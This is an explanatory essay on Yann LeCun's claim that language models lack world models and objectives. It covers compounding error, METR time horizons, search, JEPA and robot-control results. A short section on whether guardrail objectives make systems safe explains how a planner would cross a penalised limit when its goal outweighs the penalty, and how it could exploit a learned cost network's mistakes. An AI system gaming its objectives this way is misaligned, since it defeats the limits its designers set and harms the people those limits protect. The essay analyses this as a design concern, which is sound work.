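# Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models and objectives

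## What does LeCun say that language models lack?

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs. He argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not reach human-level intelligence however far companies scale them up. In his view, they cannot predict the results of their actions and do not choose actions by checking such predictions against a goal.

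LeCun proposed an alternative in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", and later called the design "objective-driven AI". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a similar complaint about language models but proposes a different solution.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the first and longest stage of training, engineers collect a very large body of text and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. Take the sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke." Given everything up to "and", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.4 to "broke", 0.3 to "shattered" and almost nothing to "purple". The text continues with "broke", so the training algorithm nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers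 that fix what the network computes, to make "broke" a little more probable next time. The quantity that the algorithm reduces is the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.4 for the right token adds 0.92 to the loss, and a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22. Nobody has to label the data, because the right token is already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict hidden or future parts of its input from the rest.

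The model writes by running a function in a loop. Each time, the function computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks one (usually by a weighted random draw) and adds it to the text for the next round. This process is called "autoregressive". The forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* includes in its definition of the term that the function stays the same in every round.

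Companies then train the model further, first to imitate example answers written by experts and then with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. LeCun describes RL in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in *Daedalus* with James Manyika, who heads research at Google. The model produces many outputs, people rate them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good outputs more likely. If the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can run or check them instead of a human rater. This training leads models to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because answers reached that way pass the check more often. RL changes which tokens the model is likely to produce, but the model still produces them through the same loop.

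### World models and objectives

People use "world model" loosely for anything a network has picked up about how things are. LeCun means something narrower: a predictor that takes the state of the world at time t and an action that the system imagines taking, and gives the state at time t + 1. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of teaching slides on the position paper, gives it as a formula:

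s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

If the state is a glass at the edge of a table and the action is a push, the next state is a glass on the floor. LeCun also recognises models without the action term. An astronomer, for example, can predict where Mars will be next year but cannot move it. A system that has to act needs the action term, because it must compare what would happen if it pushed the glass with what would happen if it did not.

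The other basic term is "objective", which is easy to confuse with the loss because both are minimised. During training, the training algorithm minimises the loss by changing the model's parameters. An objective, or cost, in LeCun's sense is something the system minimises after training, each time it acts, by varying its *plan* while the parameters stay fixed. In the 2022 design, as Wollowski summarises it, a part called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and a cost function C gives each predicted state a number that is higher the worse the state is. The actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost, ΣC(s[t]), and carries out the first action or the first few. If the system then observes the new situation and plans again, engineers call this model-predictive control.

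Like the loss, the reward in a language model's RL training shapes the parameters but is not computed when the model answers a user's question.

### The claim in three parts

The *Daedalus* conversation is LeCun's most careful statement of his case, and the talks he gave during 2026 fill in some of it.

LeCun first claims that language models do not predict the consequences of actions. He is referring to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can send messages, edit files or run programs. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him saying that "almost none of those systems" can predict the outcome of what they do, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that in Seoul in October he applied the point to any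 system that acts "in the real world or the digital world". On this view, an agent that deletes a folder needs a world model, just as a robot that loads a dishwasher does.

LeCun also says that language models lack search: "There's no search in a pure LLM." He told Manyika that classical AI used one component to propose candidate solutions and another to check whether they were any good. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built their General Problem Solver on this idea in the 1950s, but researchers then found that most interesting problems have far too many candidates to try. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the work grows exponentially with the number of cities. Chess and Go programs deal with this by using one network trained to suggest promising moves and another trained to judge the resulting positions. LeCun says a language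 model has nothing like this and produces its answer token by token, without optimising anything.

He concludes that a language model needs training for every situation it may encounter, whereas a system that can plan can work out what to do in a situation it has never met. He says a model that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid" when users ask one of the many rare, odd variants of a question that no fine-tuning covers.

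LeCun's claim applies only to "pure" LLMs. In some systems, a language model writes many candidate answers, and a separate network rates them and picks the best. LeCun calls these systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their method "generate-and-select", and he agreed when Manyika suggested that this is a form of search. His wording therefore excludes a program that drafts a hundred proofs and keeps the one that a checker accepts, but it still covers a single model that reasons at length before answering, because nothing compares its answer with alternatives. He considers the search in systems built around language models very primitive, and he thinks it should run over abstract continuous representations, as he believes human thought does, instead of strings of tokens.

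LeCun argues that video is harder to predict than text. A model can't know for certain which word comes next in a sentence, but it can give every candidate a probability because the vocabulary is finite. Video has far too many possible frames to list this way. Even a grey picture of ten by ten pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^240 possible versions, and a real video frame has about a million pixels in colour. LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible frames "mathematically intractable". Researchers have tried to get round this by cutting frames into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun told Manyika, "Frankly, it doesn't work that well."

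Most of what a camera records is also impossible to predict and not worth predicting. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's article on the 2022 paper quotes LeCun's example of a self-driving car, which has to anticipate other cars, cyclists and a child running after a ball. The scene may also include leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond behind the trees, and a model that tries to predict every pixel uses computation on these details. In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun draws a comparison with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule in it. He wants networks to find descriptions of that sort for themselves, and his proposed architecture, JEPA, is an attempt to achieve this.

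These claims don't have to be true together. A chess program can predict the result of each move perfectly and search for a good one without processing any video.

### How the wording changed between 2022 and 2026

LeCun published his position paper in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and aimed it at two groups of colleagues. As Gilbert + Tobin recount it, he told those who relied on reinforcement learning that their method was "extremely sample-inefficient" and needed huge numbers of trials to learn simple tasks. He told those who wanted ever larger models trained on tokens that size would not produce the kind of intelligence that matters. Both approaches lacked common sense, which he described as a collection of world models that tell an agent what is likely, plausible or impossible. He presented the paper as a sketch, and in a ZDNET interview that year, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he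 compared it to explaining the basic principles of rockets without being able to give the details of how to build one.

Once chatbots had become popular, his language hardened. In his talks of 2023 and 2024 the word was "doomed". Slides from a lecture at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, show this version at its fullest. Autoregressive models, he wrote there, "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and are not controllable, and he backed this with a short formula according to which errors pile up as an answer gets longer. He credited the models with being good for writing assistance, first drafts, stylistic polishing and help with code. His list of what they are *not* good for was longer:

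- factual and consistent answers
- information more recent than their training
- behaving properly
- reasoning, planning and mathematics
- using tools such as search engines and calculators

At best, he added, they approximate two areas of the brain that handle language, Broca's and Wernicke's, and leave out the prefrontal cortex.

LeCun was still using the slide in September 2025. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that he again called the models doomed at a New York University seminar, though the formula now included the condition "assuming independence of errors". He advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on LLMs.

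During 2026 LeCun credited language models with much more ability than before, and argued mainly that they cannot handle the physical world. At Davos in January, according to Fortune (2026), he explained their success by saying that "language is easy" and conceded that they pass the bar exam and write code. At Brown in April he called AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". In Paris in July, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or data from industrial sensors.

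LeCun conceded the most in his Seoul talk of 12 October. In *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, Jo (2026) of The Korea Herald reports him as saying that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old manages without training. In Jo's account, the models lack a *reliable* understanding of physical cause and effect. Nam, who covered the same event for The Korea Times, reports him as saying that next-word prediction excels at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics. Two and a half years earlier, LeCun had listed mathematics among the things the models were not good for.

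LeCun had also changed his position on safety. According to a Korean-language report of the event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In the same report, he qualified his praise, saying that outside mathematics and software, current AI replays knowledge that humans have already accumulated.

LeCun often compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a four-year-old has taken in, and his figures changed over the same period. In the Harvard slides he put the text at 2 × 10^13 bytes and the child's visual input at 1.1 × 10^15, about fifty times more. By the 2025 seminar the figures were 0.9 × 10^14 for the model and 1.1 × 10^14 for the child. In Paris he said that a four-year-old has seen "as much training data as the biggest LLMs". Each time he concludes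 that children learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that text does not carry that knowledge.

LeCun's examples have hardly changed since 2022. He says a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours and a child clears the dinner table the first time someone asks, but no machine does either.

### What he does not claim

In an interview with Gamble, one of his company's investors, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said that today's language models are useful and have a market. Asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no." Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in the Paris talk he also called the models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but said they will not lead to real intelligence.

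LeCun does not object to neural networks or to learning by prediction. He promoted self-supervised learning for years before language models made it well known, and he told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of it worked so well for text. He had expected the breakthrough to come from video, which turned out to be much harder.

LeCun told Manyika there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science, and in the Harvard slides he predicts that they will eventually surpass people. He dislikes the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, since a thirty-dollar gadget can beat a person at chess. He told the audience at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path towards human intelligence, without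 having reached it.

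## Do his arguments against language models hold?

LeCun argues that a language model's errors accumulate as its text gets longer, that it does a fixed amount of computation per token and no search, that it has no objective while it writes, and that it has no world model.

### Compounding error

Suppose that at each token a model has a probability e of stepping outside the set of correct answers. If slips at different tokens are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains none is

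P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 1,000-token answer a 0.004% chance. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the formula to LeCun's 2022 position paper, but it seems to date from slides he prepared for a New York University debate in March 2023. In posts copied on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely".

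The algebra is correct. Miranda lists the assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, slips are independent, and a model that has gone wrong never gets back. Dropping the last one changes the result completely. Let r be the probability, per token, that a model which is off track returns to a correct path. The chance p of being on track then changes from one token to the next like this:

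p[t+1] = p[t](1 − e) + (1 − p[t])r

The share of paths that are on track, p, levels off when as many paths return as go astray. This happens at p = r/(e + r), where e is the chance per token that a path goes astray and r is the chance per token that a stray path returns. For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that share is about 91%. It gets close to this level within about thirty tokens and stays there however long the model writes.

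| Tokens | e = 0.01, no recovery | e = 0.001, no recovery | e = 0.01, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 91% |

A model can recover from a mistake. For example, it may drop a minus sign while solving an equation, find that its solution doesn't fit, and go back to correct it. The mistake is still in the text, but the final answer is right. This helps only when the end result is what counts. In a medical leaflet, every sentence has to be true, so someone would have to remove the errors before printing. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the email back.

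LeCun seems to have accepted part of this early on. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said that a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model could solve the problem.

Much of the data on how well real models recover from mistakes comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents on software and research tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant risk of failure per human minute fits METR's data well. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under this formula, a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of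 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that allows the risk of failure to rise or fall during a task. The risk appeared to fall for every model, and it fell faster for humans.

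Neither conclusion is safe, because Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve drawn across many tasks can't show how the risk of failure changes within one of them. Suppose half the tasks of every length carry a 5% risk per minute and the other half carry 0.1%. For very short tasks, the average risk is about 2.6% per minute. At an hour, nearly all the successes come from the easy half, so the risk appears to have dropped to 0.3% per minute, although it never changed within any task. Zhao then looked at repeated runs of the same task, which help to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. For five frontier models in METR's first data release, the runs pointed to a risk that rises over at least part of a task. In the later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results depend on assumptions that can't be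 checked with the data.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. The researchers then edited the record of each model's earlier answers to include more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, even for models with over 200 billion parameters. LeCun's formula therefore understates the problem for these models, because e grows as errors accumulate.

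Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They weren't recovering from those errors, though, because the researchers scored each addition separately, whether or not the starting total was right, and the models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Reasoning kept e from growing and also made it very small. In a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

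Some direct evidence also suggests that models can recover from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined 63 failed runs by an older and a newer model and found the newer one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them.

Sinha and colleagues point out that, under the same formula, a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. METR's horizons have grown roughly like this. On Ord's constant-risk model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in early 2025 corresponds to a 1.2% risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which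 corresponds to a 0.1% risk. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

METR added much longer tasks for its November report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. For a forty-hour task, the risk of failure would be 0.03% per minute. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Models still reliably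 complete only much shorter tasks than these figures suggest. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time.

LeCun was right that training doesn't bring e to zero. But the formula puts no lower limit on e, and a model only needs e to be small enough for the length of the job. Miranda (2026) suggests in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that the large labs used more data and computing power to reduce e until the models could keep going for longer than most users need. LeCun was wrong to call these systems "doomed", since they now complete a week's work about half the time.

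### Fixed computation and no search

In his Harvard slides, LeCun also objects that language models have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output". A language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each of which uses the output of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 steps in sequence before it picks a token, whether the question is what 2 + 2 is or whether a thirty-digit number is prime.

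That is true of each token, but a model can write many tokens before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the ones after it, so it can write down an intermediate result and build on it. If the 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, it can do up to 80,000 steps in sequence, and it can write more when the problem is harder. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than a handful of numbers when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, could add over 100.

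A program can add search to a language model by generating many answers and selecting one. If the model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The gain depends on having a checker that can identify a correct answer. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among answers instead, and it barely increased the number of steps that models could handle.

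Proofs best illustrate LeCun's objection that this search is primitive and takes place in the wrong space. Two proofs that express the same idea in different words are different strings of tokens. A program that samples strings may therefore mostly produce rewordings of one bad idea, whereas a search over the ideas themselves would try each one once.

A language model can get some of this benefit by writing several outlines and comparing them before it fills one in. Reasoning models also search a little within a single answer, when they try an approach, find a fault in it and start again. So the claim that language models do no search is no longer true of current systems. LeCun's remaining claim is about efficiency, and testing it would require running both kinds of search on the same problems.

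### Rewards, objectives and the proofs of 2026

Pretraining scores a model only on how well it predicts existing text, so a false proof that reads like a textbook proof can score well. RL with a proof checker rewards only valid proofs, including ones unlike any a human would write. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be why reasoning models didn't copy their earlier mistakes, since RL can weaken a model's tendency to continue text in the most likely way and direct it towards completing the task.

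As it writes, though, the model still has no cost function that it must minimise. One kind of chess program looks ahead through thousands of positions, scores them and plays the move that leads to the best one. Another kind has learned from millions of games and plays whatever move its network rates highest, without looking ahead. Both are built to win, but only the first has an objective in LeCun's sense. After RL, a language model is more like the second. A network may learn to do some optimising internally, but RL doesn't require it.

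The difference matters when the goal changes. An engineer can make the look-ahead program try to lose by reversing its scoring function, while the instinctive program would need new training. A language model falls in between, because it will usually pursue a new goal given in the prompt, but its design doesn't guarantee this. LeCun wants that guarantee, and in a debate with Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, he proposed systems with fixed goals and guardrails that rule out certain actions, as The Decoder reported.

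A model can do a lot without such an objective. LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, assuming, as most experts do, that P ≠ NP. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the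 proof uses a completely new construction.

Mathematics has to come off LeCun's list, because it is hard to see how anyone could find these proofs without reasoning. The proofs are also relevant to his formula, since a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, so every step does have to be right. Agents that work with a checker can meet that standard by repairing a step until it passes.

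LeCun could reply, correctly by his own definition, that thousands of agents with a proof checker are not a "pure" LLM. But companies now build their strongest systems this way, so an argument about pure LLMs is little help in judging what those systems can do.

However, mathematics and programming are the easiest fields for the models. A checker can grade millions of attempts during training for very little money, and it can also discard failed attempts when the model works on a new problem. A failed proof does no harm and leaves the problem unchanged. The written statement also fully specifies the problem, whereas a robot has to guess what is behind a closed cupboard door.

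The models do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November tests. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. RL is hard to apply to such work because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The earlier time horizons don't reflect this weakness because, as Ord noted in 2025, a computer could score every task in METR's original set.

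### World models inside language models

Most experiments on this question have tested whether language models represent the current state, not whether they predict how an action would change it.

The best-known experiment used the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, without the board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves almost every time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small extra network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal activity. For a model trained on computer-generated games, the probe got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different board position, the model began to predict moves that were legal in that position, so it was using its internal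 representation of the board.

A network can predict well without having a good model of what produces the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and looked for a formula that matched its outputs. The result looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of solar systems produced different formulas. The network had learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but for little else. Similarly, networks the researchers trained on Othello tended to mix up boards that allow the same next moves.

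The orbit network wasn't trained on physics books, so its failure doesn't show that a large language model has no concept of gravity. But the failure does support LeCun's suspicion that a system can predict its data well without learning how the world that produced the data works. Brown disagreed in the debate. He pointed out that current models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found internal circuits for mathematics that nobody programmed. LeCun replied that the models still don't understand physical reality.

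This evidence doesn't show whether a language model predicts the results of its own actions. Othello-GPT comes close, because it updates its board after every move, but it never uses the board to choose a winning move. Large language models can predict consequences whenever the situation and the action can be described in words. Given "She pushed the glass off the table and it", a model puts most of its probability on continuations in which the glass falls or breaks. An agent can also write down what a command will do before running it. LeCun's claim that language models can't predict consequences is therefore too strong for anything that text describes well. It is much less clear how accurate such predictions are and whether agents make them before they act.

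METR's time horizons don't show whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions. An agent may finish a week-long programming task because it foresees the effect of each change, or because it makes the change, runs the tests and fixes whatever breaks, and it gets the same score either way. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback, as one would expect if they rely heavily on trial and error. A better test would use actions that can't be undone and require the agent to predict the result of each one before taking it.

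## How would LeCun's alternative work, and what has it achieved?

LeCun wants machines to learn mostly from video, and part of his case is the comparison between what a child sees and what a language model reads. For the child's side of it, LeCun took 16,000 waking hours in the first four years and 2 million optic nerve fibres that each carry about 10 bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 s × 2,000,000 × 10 bytes/s ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

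That is about 58 times the text, which he put at 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each. He rounded the ratio down to 50. At this rate, a baby takes in more data in the first 280 waking hours of life, or less than a month, than the language model does from its text.

One objection is that most of these bytes are redundant, since each moment looks almost exactly like the one before, which is why video compresses so well. If 99% of the visual data were repetition, about 1.15 × 10^13 bytes would remain, less than the text. LeCun has answered that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a model can predict a hidden part of its input only if the rest contains information about it. A model can't learn anything from random noise, however much there is. He is right, but this doesn't establish how much a child learns per byte. In his later figures, the amounts of visual data and text are also nearly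 equal, so the case for video depends on what models learn from it.

### How JEPA learns

A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs. In an example from LeCun's 2022 paper, x is a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is what happens next. One neural network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x. A second encoder turns y into s_y. These representations might contain the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees. A third network, the predictor, estimates s_y from s_x.

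The first clip doesn't show which way the car will turn. The predictor therefore gets an extra input, the latent variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves open. Here z could be 0 for left and 1 for right. The energy of a pair is the prediction error:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures how far apart the real and predicted representations are. The system looks for the z that gives the lowest energy, and this minimum is the energy of the pair.

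Suppose s_y is a single number, −1 for the left branch and +1 for the right, and D is the squared difference. If the car ends up at −0.9, the energy is 0.01 with z = 0 and 3.61 with z = 1, so the pair's energy is the lower of the two, 0.01. If the car ends up at 0, among the trees between the branches, the energy is 1 with either value of z. Low energy means that a future fits the past. Without z, the predictor would learn to predict the average of left and right turns, which is 0. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, blame this kind of averaging for the blurry pictures that networks produce when they have to make a single prediction.

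The latent variable z must carry little information. If z could hold as much information as s_y, the predictor could copy z without using x, and every pair would have zero energy.

Training can also fail if both encoders output the same constant for every input. The predictor then only has to output that constant, so the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to train the network to give mismatched pairs high energy, but the number of pairs it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the representation.

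LeCun prefers regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss. VICReg, a method from 2021, penalises any component of the representation that hardly varies across a batch of inputs, which discourages the model from giving every input the same output. It also penalises correlations between components, so that they don't all record the same thing. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, goes further by pushing the overall distribution of representations towards a Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

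JEPA can ignore details that are hard to predict, such as leaves moving in the wind. But some hard-to-predict events are important, such as a child running into the road. In his 2022 paper, LeCun acknowledges that the design of the networks determines which details they keep, and suggests also training them to predict quantities that matter for the task.

### The six modules and how they plan

JEPA is LeCun's proposal for the world model, which is one of six modules in the 2022 design. The actor uses it to search for the plan with the lowest cost. The cost module has two parts: engineers fix the intrinsic cost, while the critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The other three modules support the planning:

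- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The modules are differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost. It can then adjust the whole plan gradually to lower that cost, without trying anything in the real world. Planning this way is slow, so the design also includes a faster network that learns to imitate the planner's results, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking.

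In the Harvard slides, LeCun divides the costs into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which penalise dangerous states. For example, a gripper might start at position 0 and have three steps, of at most 1 each, to reach a target at position 3. The task cost would be the gripper's final squared distance from the target, and the guardrail would add 10 if the gripper passed position 2.

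| Final position | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The gripper stops at 2, where the cost is 1. Nobody had to train it to stop there, and an engineer could move the limit by changing one number.

### Are such systems safe by design?

LeCun's slides claim that guardrail objectives can make these systems "safe by construction", whereas companies have to fine-tune language models to behave well. But if a guardrail only adds a penalty for crossing a limit, a planner will cross it when the goal outweighs the penalty. For example, if the gripper's target is moved to 6 and it has six steps, stopping at 2 gives a total penalty of 16, while going all the way gives only 10, so it crosses the limit. Engineers can avoid this by ruling out forbidden states altogether.

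Even then, the planner checks *predicted* states. Suppose the world model predicts that each movement will cover only 80% of its real distance. The planner chooses moves of 1, 1 and 0.5 and predicts that the gripper will end exactly at 2. Without a new observation along the way, the gripper ends at 2.5.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and even kind machines, but objects that someone would first have to solve the difficult technical problem of specifying the intrinsic cost. A programmer can easily write a condition such as "position greater than 2". But in the 2022 paper LeCun also proposes an intrinsic cost that makes a robot feel good when people nearby are happy, and there is no simple formula for people's happiness. The world model learns its own representations, so nobody knows in advance which numbers in them represent a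 person in pain. Engineers could train a network to recognise pain, but the planner would then search for states that this network scores well, including any that it scores well by mistake.

LeCun's slides list learning the cost modules as an unsolved problem. He proposes to align these systems by trial and error in closed test environments, and compares designing objectives to making laws. Unlike a language model, his design gives engineers a separate objective that they can inspect and change. The system's safety still depends on that objective and on the accuracy of the world model.

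### What JEPA models have learned from video

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they stare. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of V-JEPA, a JEPA trained to predict masked parts of videos. The researchers showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and measured its "surprise", the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it then computed from the video.

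V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Guessing would give 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of video also beat chance on IntPhys. The models did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden. The researchers found no significant advantage over untrained networks on tests of collisions or of whether solid objects can pass through each other.

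A model that predicted pixels and two language models that accept video scored close to chance. This comparison is now old, since one of the language models was Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues also had to test the language models somewhat differently. They couldn't measure surprise in them, so they asked them which clip was impossible.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a 2025 opinion paper, gives less support to LeCun's comparison with children. Training V-JEPA on footage from cameras worn by three young children did not significantly improve its performance on a harder physics test, although the footage covered only a small part of what the children saw.

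### V-JEPA 2 and robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested both stages of LeCun's plan, first learning from video and then learning to act. They trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on over a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with the robot's movements as an extra input.

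The team used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. For each task, the model received a picture of the goal and searched for the action whose predicted result was closest to it. The arm carried out that action, and the model then used a new camera image to replan. The model received no reward and no training on the specific tasks.

The arms reached a given position every time. They picked up a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. They moved a cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 attempts. Octo, a robot controller trained to imitate human demonstrations, succeeded in 15% of attempts with the cup and 10% with the box on the same moving tasks. V-JEPA 2 took about 16 seconds to plan each action, which is too slow for most practical work.

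These results support LeCun's claim that a robot can learn much of what it needs by watching. They also show that his own systems face compounding error. V-JEPA 2's action model is autoregressive, like a language model, so any error in a predicted state carries over into later predictions. Observing the scene again after each action limits these errors, just as running tests helps a language model that writes code.

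### Small world models and what they provably learn

LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues published in March 2026, uses LeJEPA's method to train an encoder and a predictor that takes actions as input, both together from pixels. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other systems on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into position. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 75% for a program that imitates expert demonstrations. On a second task, in which a simulated robot handles a cube, the imitation program succeeded 84% of the time and LeWorldModel 72%.

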